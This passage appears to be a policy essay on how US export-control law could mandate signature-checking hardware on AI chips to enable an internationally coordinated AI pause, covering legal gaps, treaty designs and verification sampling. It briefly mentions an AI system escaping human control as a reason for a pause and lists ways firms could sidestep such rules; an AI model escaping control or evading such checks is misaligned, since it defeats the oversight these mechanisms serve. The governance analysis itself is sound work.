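The German sale is the easy case because 734.9(h) already covers the chips. Nvidia could add the feature or apply for a licence, and would probably add the feature.

The rule would not apply to chips already running abroad. BIS could threaten the owner's future supplies, as it did when it gave data centres 90 days to get a licence, but it could not order the owner to add the check. These chips would gradually matter less. If the world's computing power doubled every year and no chips wore out, those installed before the rule would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

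Buyers would also have good reason to stock up before the rule took effect, as Chinese chipmakers did with Dutch and Japanese machines in 2023. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip plants, chips and data centres, partly to prevent such stockpiles.

If the German carmaker sold its old H100s to a start-up in Berlin, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need a licence unless the chips had the feature. The carmaker could avoid this requirement by renting out the computing power instead. An investor could also buy the subsidiary that owned the chips, which would probably not count as a transfer because their legal user would stay the same. BIS is stricter about parties named on a licence. Its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* calls for a new application after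 a merger or acquisition.

For Chinese-made chips, the rule would add another requirement to those that Huawei and SMIC already disregard. It might deter some foreign buyers, who could face penalties under General Prohibition Ten.

### Why chips in the United States escape

A chip flown from Taiwan to Texas is an import, not a reexport, because a reexport must go to a foreign country, which BIS describes in its guidance as "a country other than the United States".

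Once the chip is in Texas, it is subject to the EAR because everything in the United States is. But under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, moving it to Ohio or Puerto Rico is not an export, reexport or transfer, and neither is using it. The rule would apply only if the owner sent the chip abroad, for example by selling it second-hand to a company in Brazil.

BIS could not close this gap by rewriting its regulations, because ECRA's own definitions in the U.S. Code are much the same. They do leave a small opening, because ECRA lists acts that "export" includes without limiting the term to them, and General Prohibition Three forbids people to "export from abroad" certain foreign-made items without a licence. BIS could argue that a chip leaving Taiwan for Texas is an export from abroad, but the argument is weak because it would make an export statute cover imports into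 the United States.

Chips that travel through a third country are a partial exception. Suppose a factory in Mexico builds Taiwanese-made chips into servers for Texas. The chips move from one foreign country to another, and assembling servers in Mexico probably counts as more than transit. The rule would then apply to these chips, but not to identical ones flown directly to Texas. Server makers could avoid the rule by moving the assembly to the United States.

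If American customers bought 85% of all accelerators, the share CNAS estimated for Nvidia's H200, the rule could stop at most 15% of accelerators, far short of the cut of at least 90% Buterin had in mind.

Covering the rest would take an act of Congress under its power over interstate commerce. The act would have to ban the sale of powerful accelerators without the feature, whether they were made in Taiwan or Arizona. It would also need rules for chips already running in American data centres, including a deadline for adding the check and perhaps compensation. Congress would have to decide whether to exempt the military, an exemption of the kind Buterin wanted to prevent. Foster's planned bill, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, comes closest to such a law.

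A president could act without Congress by declaring an emergency and using IEEPA to block imports of chips that lack the feature. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling concerned taxes and probably leaves import bans available. But a ban would not affect chips made in the United States or already there.

### Binding the factory

BIS could close much of the gap by regulating the supplies foreign plants receive instead of the chips they make. It could require a licence to send American equipment and software to any foreign plant able to make 3A090 chips, and exempt plants that promise to make those chips only with the feature.

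A chip's destination would then no longer matter. If TSMC made this promise for its plants in Taiwan, the chips it sent to Texas would have the feature too. And BIS would only have to deal with a handful of manufacturers instead of every buyer.

The arrangement would still miss chips already installed and chips made by plants in China that ignore the rule. Plants in the United States would not be covered either, because delivering an American machine to Arizona is not an export. Foundries would also have to recognise accelerators that customers had disguised, which TSMC apparently failed to do with the dies that reached Huawei.

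Existing rules contain parts of this idea. The footnote 5 provision covers certain machines going to plants in China that make advanced chips, so BIS can control a tool according to what the plant produces. The foundry capacity certificate published in the Federal Register in January 2026 involves more of foundries' business, but it concerns particular sales to China, while the promise in this example would govern everything a plant made in class 3A090.

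Checking the promise would require access to the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some machines to an approved design, so that an international representative would have to authorise any other. They would do this at the plant that makes the guarantee processors, which would be simpler than doing it at every plant that makes AI chips. They would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. For 5,000 devices, it would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch enough altered chips to fill a large data centre than to catch a few.

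The condition would add most for chips shipped to the United States, where the legal risk is also greatest. An accelerator sent from Taiwan to Texas does not help another country's military, yet BIS would be using its power over exported machines to decide what Americans could buy. A court might see this as product regulation that Congress had not authorised, though a challenger would still face the narrow review under which FedEx lost. BIS would also have little control over machines that plants already owned, except by refusing parts and servicing.

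Taiwan would probably object to American officials deciding what its largest company could make for customers worldwide. It depends on the United States for its security and is less likely than France was in 1982 to order a company to defy Washington. But it could reasonably ask to impose the requirement under its own law. The condition would also give foreign firms more reason to drop American suppliers, an incentive CNAS described. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could offer machines that don't carry the condition, although no leading plant can yet operate without American machines.

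### Foreign key holders

ECRA defines a "foreign person" to include foreign governments and international organisations. BIS could therefore license such a body to receive American signing equipment, on conditions such as protecting its secret key. These conditions would be harder to enforce than those on a company, because BIS can fine a company far more easily than a foreign ministry.

US export rules offer partial precedents for giving foreigners a role. The 1996 encryption rule allowed approved key holders outside the United States. BIS's licensing procedure also allows time for consulting other governments, or for a multilateral review, where an international arrangement requires it, but BIS still makes the final decision on the licence. Under the signature rule, however, a foreign body could stop a chip years after BIS had allowed the sale.

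An American court might object that BIS had given away its authority. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about telephone regulation, that agencies generally cannot hand their decisions to outside bodies unless Congress allows it. It also accepted that an agency may require an outsider's approval before giving its own, if that condition is reasonable. BIS would argue that it had made the decision itself by finding that only chips dependent on all three signatures were safe to export. That argument would be stronger if the rule specified when the signers could refuse. If they could refuse for any reason, BIS would find it hard to show that their decisions were related to export control.

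Foreign governments would have a more basic objection, because an export rule without a matching domestic law would let the American signer stop chips in Germany and Japan without stopping any in Texas. Foreign signers could stop each other's chips but not American ones. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed another's security hardware might exploit flaws in the operating licence to restrict the other bloc's chips, but under this rule the United States could restrict foreign chips without exploiting a flaw. Buterin wanted a pause that bound everyone equally, which this rule would not provide.

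### If Washington changes its mind

If a later administration withdrew the rule, chips already sold would keep checking for signatures. Makers could remove a firmware check with an update. If the check and the public keys were built into the circuits, the three bodies would have to either keep signing for as long as anyone used the chips or publish a final set of signatures with no expiry date. Anyone who obtained such a set early could use it to ignore a pause.

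An administration might also stop enforcing the rule without repealing it, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Commerce announced that decision in a press release, and GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) later considered whether the law that makes agencies report new rules to Congress applied to the announcement. Non-enforcement would be awkward for a signature scheme because new chips could go abroad without the feature, while companies that had bought compliant ones would still depend on the signers.

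A government could also keep the rule and tell the American signer to withhold its signature, perhaps during a trade dispute. BIS can already suspend or revoke licences without notice, but that mainly stops future shipments, whereas withholding a signature would stop computers already in use in hospitals and factories. A foreign buyer would have to trust every president who might hold office during the chip's life, and the H20 payments suggest why some buyers would not.

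BIS could limit the danger by requiring only two of the three signatures. One government could then no longer halt every chip, which would make abuse and accidents less likely than under unanimity. But a justified pause would be harder to start, because two signers would have to withhold their signatures. Aarne and Petrie also consider supermajorities as an alternative to giving each approver a veto.

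### Whether a pause is an export-control purpose

ECRA's statement of policy in the U.S. Code is mostly about what foreigners might do with American goods. Its purposes include preventing terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and military programmes that pose a threat. A pause to stop people using AI to design biological weapons would fit this list fairly well.

A pause to prevent an AI system from escaping human control fits the statute's purposes less well, because an American company could cause that accident as easily as a German one. The statute mentions disruption of critical infrastructure, but only by activities undertaken "specifically" to cause it. BIS could instead rely on foreign policy, a much broader purpose that the statute also lists.

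ECRA gives more support to a pause on foreign chips alone than to one that also covers American chips. The statute is meant to preserve American military superiority and technological leadership. Stopping only foreign chips could help preserve military superiority, at least for a while, but stopping American chips as well would not obviously serve either aim. Even a foreign-only pause would hurt Nvidia's sales, and therefore the competitiveness on which, according to ECRA, technological leadership depends.

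An international agreement would best solve this problem. ECRA allows controls that fulfil declared US international obligations, so a treaty commitment to pause AI development would give the rule the purpose it lacks.

### A treaty with national laws

A treaty could rely on each country's power over its own territory. The United States would pass a law requiring the feature on chips that Americans use, Taiwan would require it in its factories, and Germany in its data centres. Nobody would need the foreign direct product rule to regulate a sale between Taiwan and Germany, though it could still help against countries that stayed outside the treaty. The American signer could not withhold its signature without harming its own country, because the chips Americans use would stop along with the others.

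Allies could begin without China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries where all the latest AI chips are made. They could jointly require location verification, remote enforcement and multiparty control. The multiparty control is narrower than Buterin's, because several parties would have to sign only before a frontier training run, and other work could continue without their signatures. It would spare the German carmaker if the chips could distinguish a frontier training run from ordinary use. But the agreement is meant to restrict other countries' access to the chips, so it would not create a pause that China had accepted.

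Including China would mean designing a chip that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, partly because a suspicious government might fear a hidden weakness. One of their solutions is to pass everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. They suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and they think the scheme would still be viable. A fault in either processor could also stop the chip from working.

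Governments could do some of the groundwork now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, setting international hardware security standards and funding research on mechanisms that verify what chips are doing. Existing export rules could help with the tracking. The paper also recommends keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries. That would make an agreement easier to enforce, but countries outside the group might be reluctant to join one that kept them out of the industry.

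American law would complicate a treaty too. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would still have to pass the domestic rules. The signers' later decisions might not bind American companies automatically. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce, as law, decisions about a pesticide made by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. It also saw constitutional problems in treating such decisions as law. Congress would do better to write into the statute that a chip must stop working when the signatures stop. A statute would also be harder to undo than a BIS rule, although presidents have withdrawn from treaties without the Senate's consent.

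The parties would have to agree on how the pause ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Most dealt instead with how one country could leave. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let members respond before an outsider catches up.

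Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, and that a country breaking the agreement therefore mainly damages its reputation. With weekly signatures, however, a departing country could stop everyone's chips two weeks after its last signature, long before its notice period ended. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require the country to sign about 17 more times, or let the remaining members replace its key.
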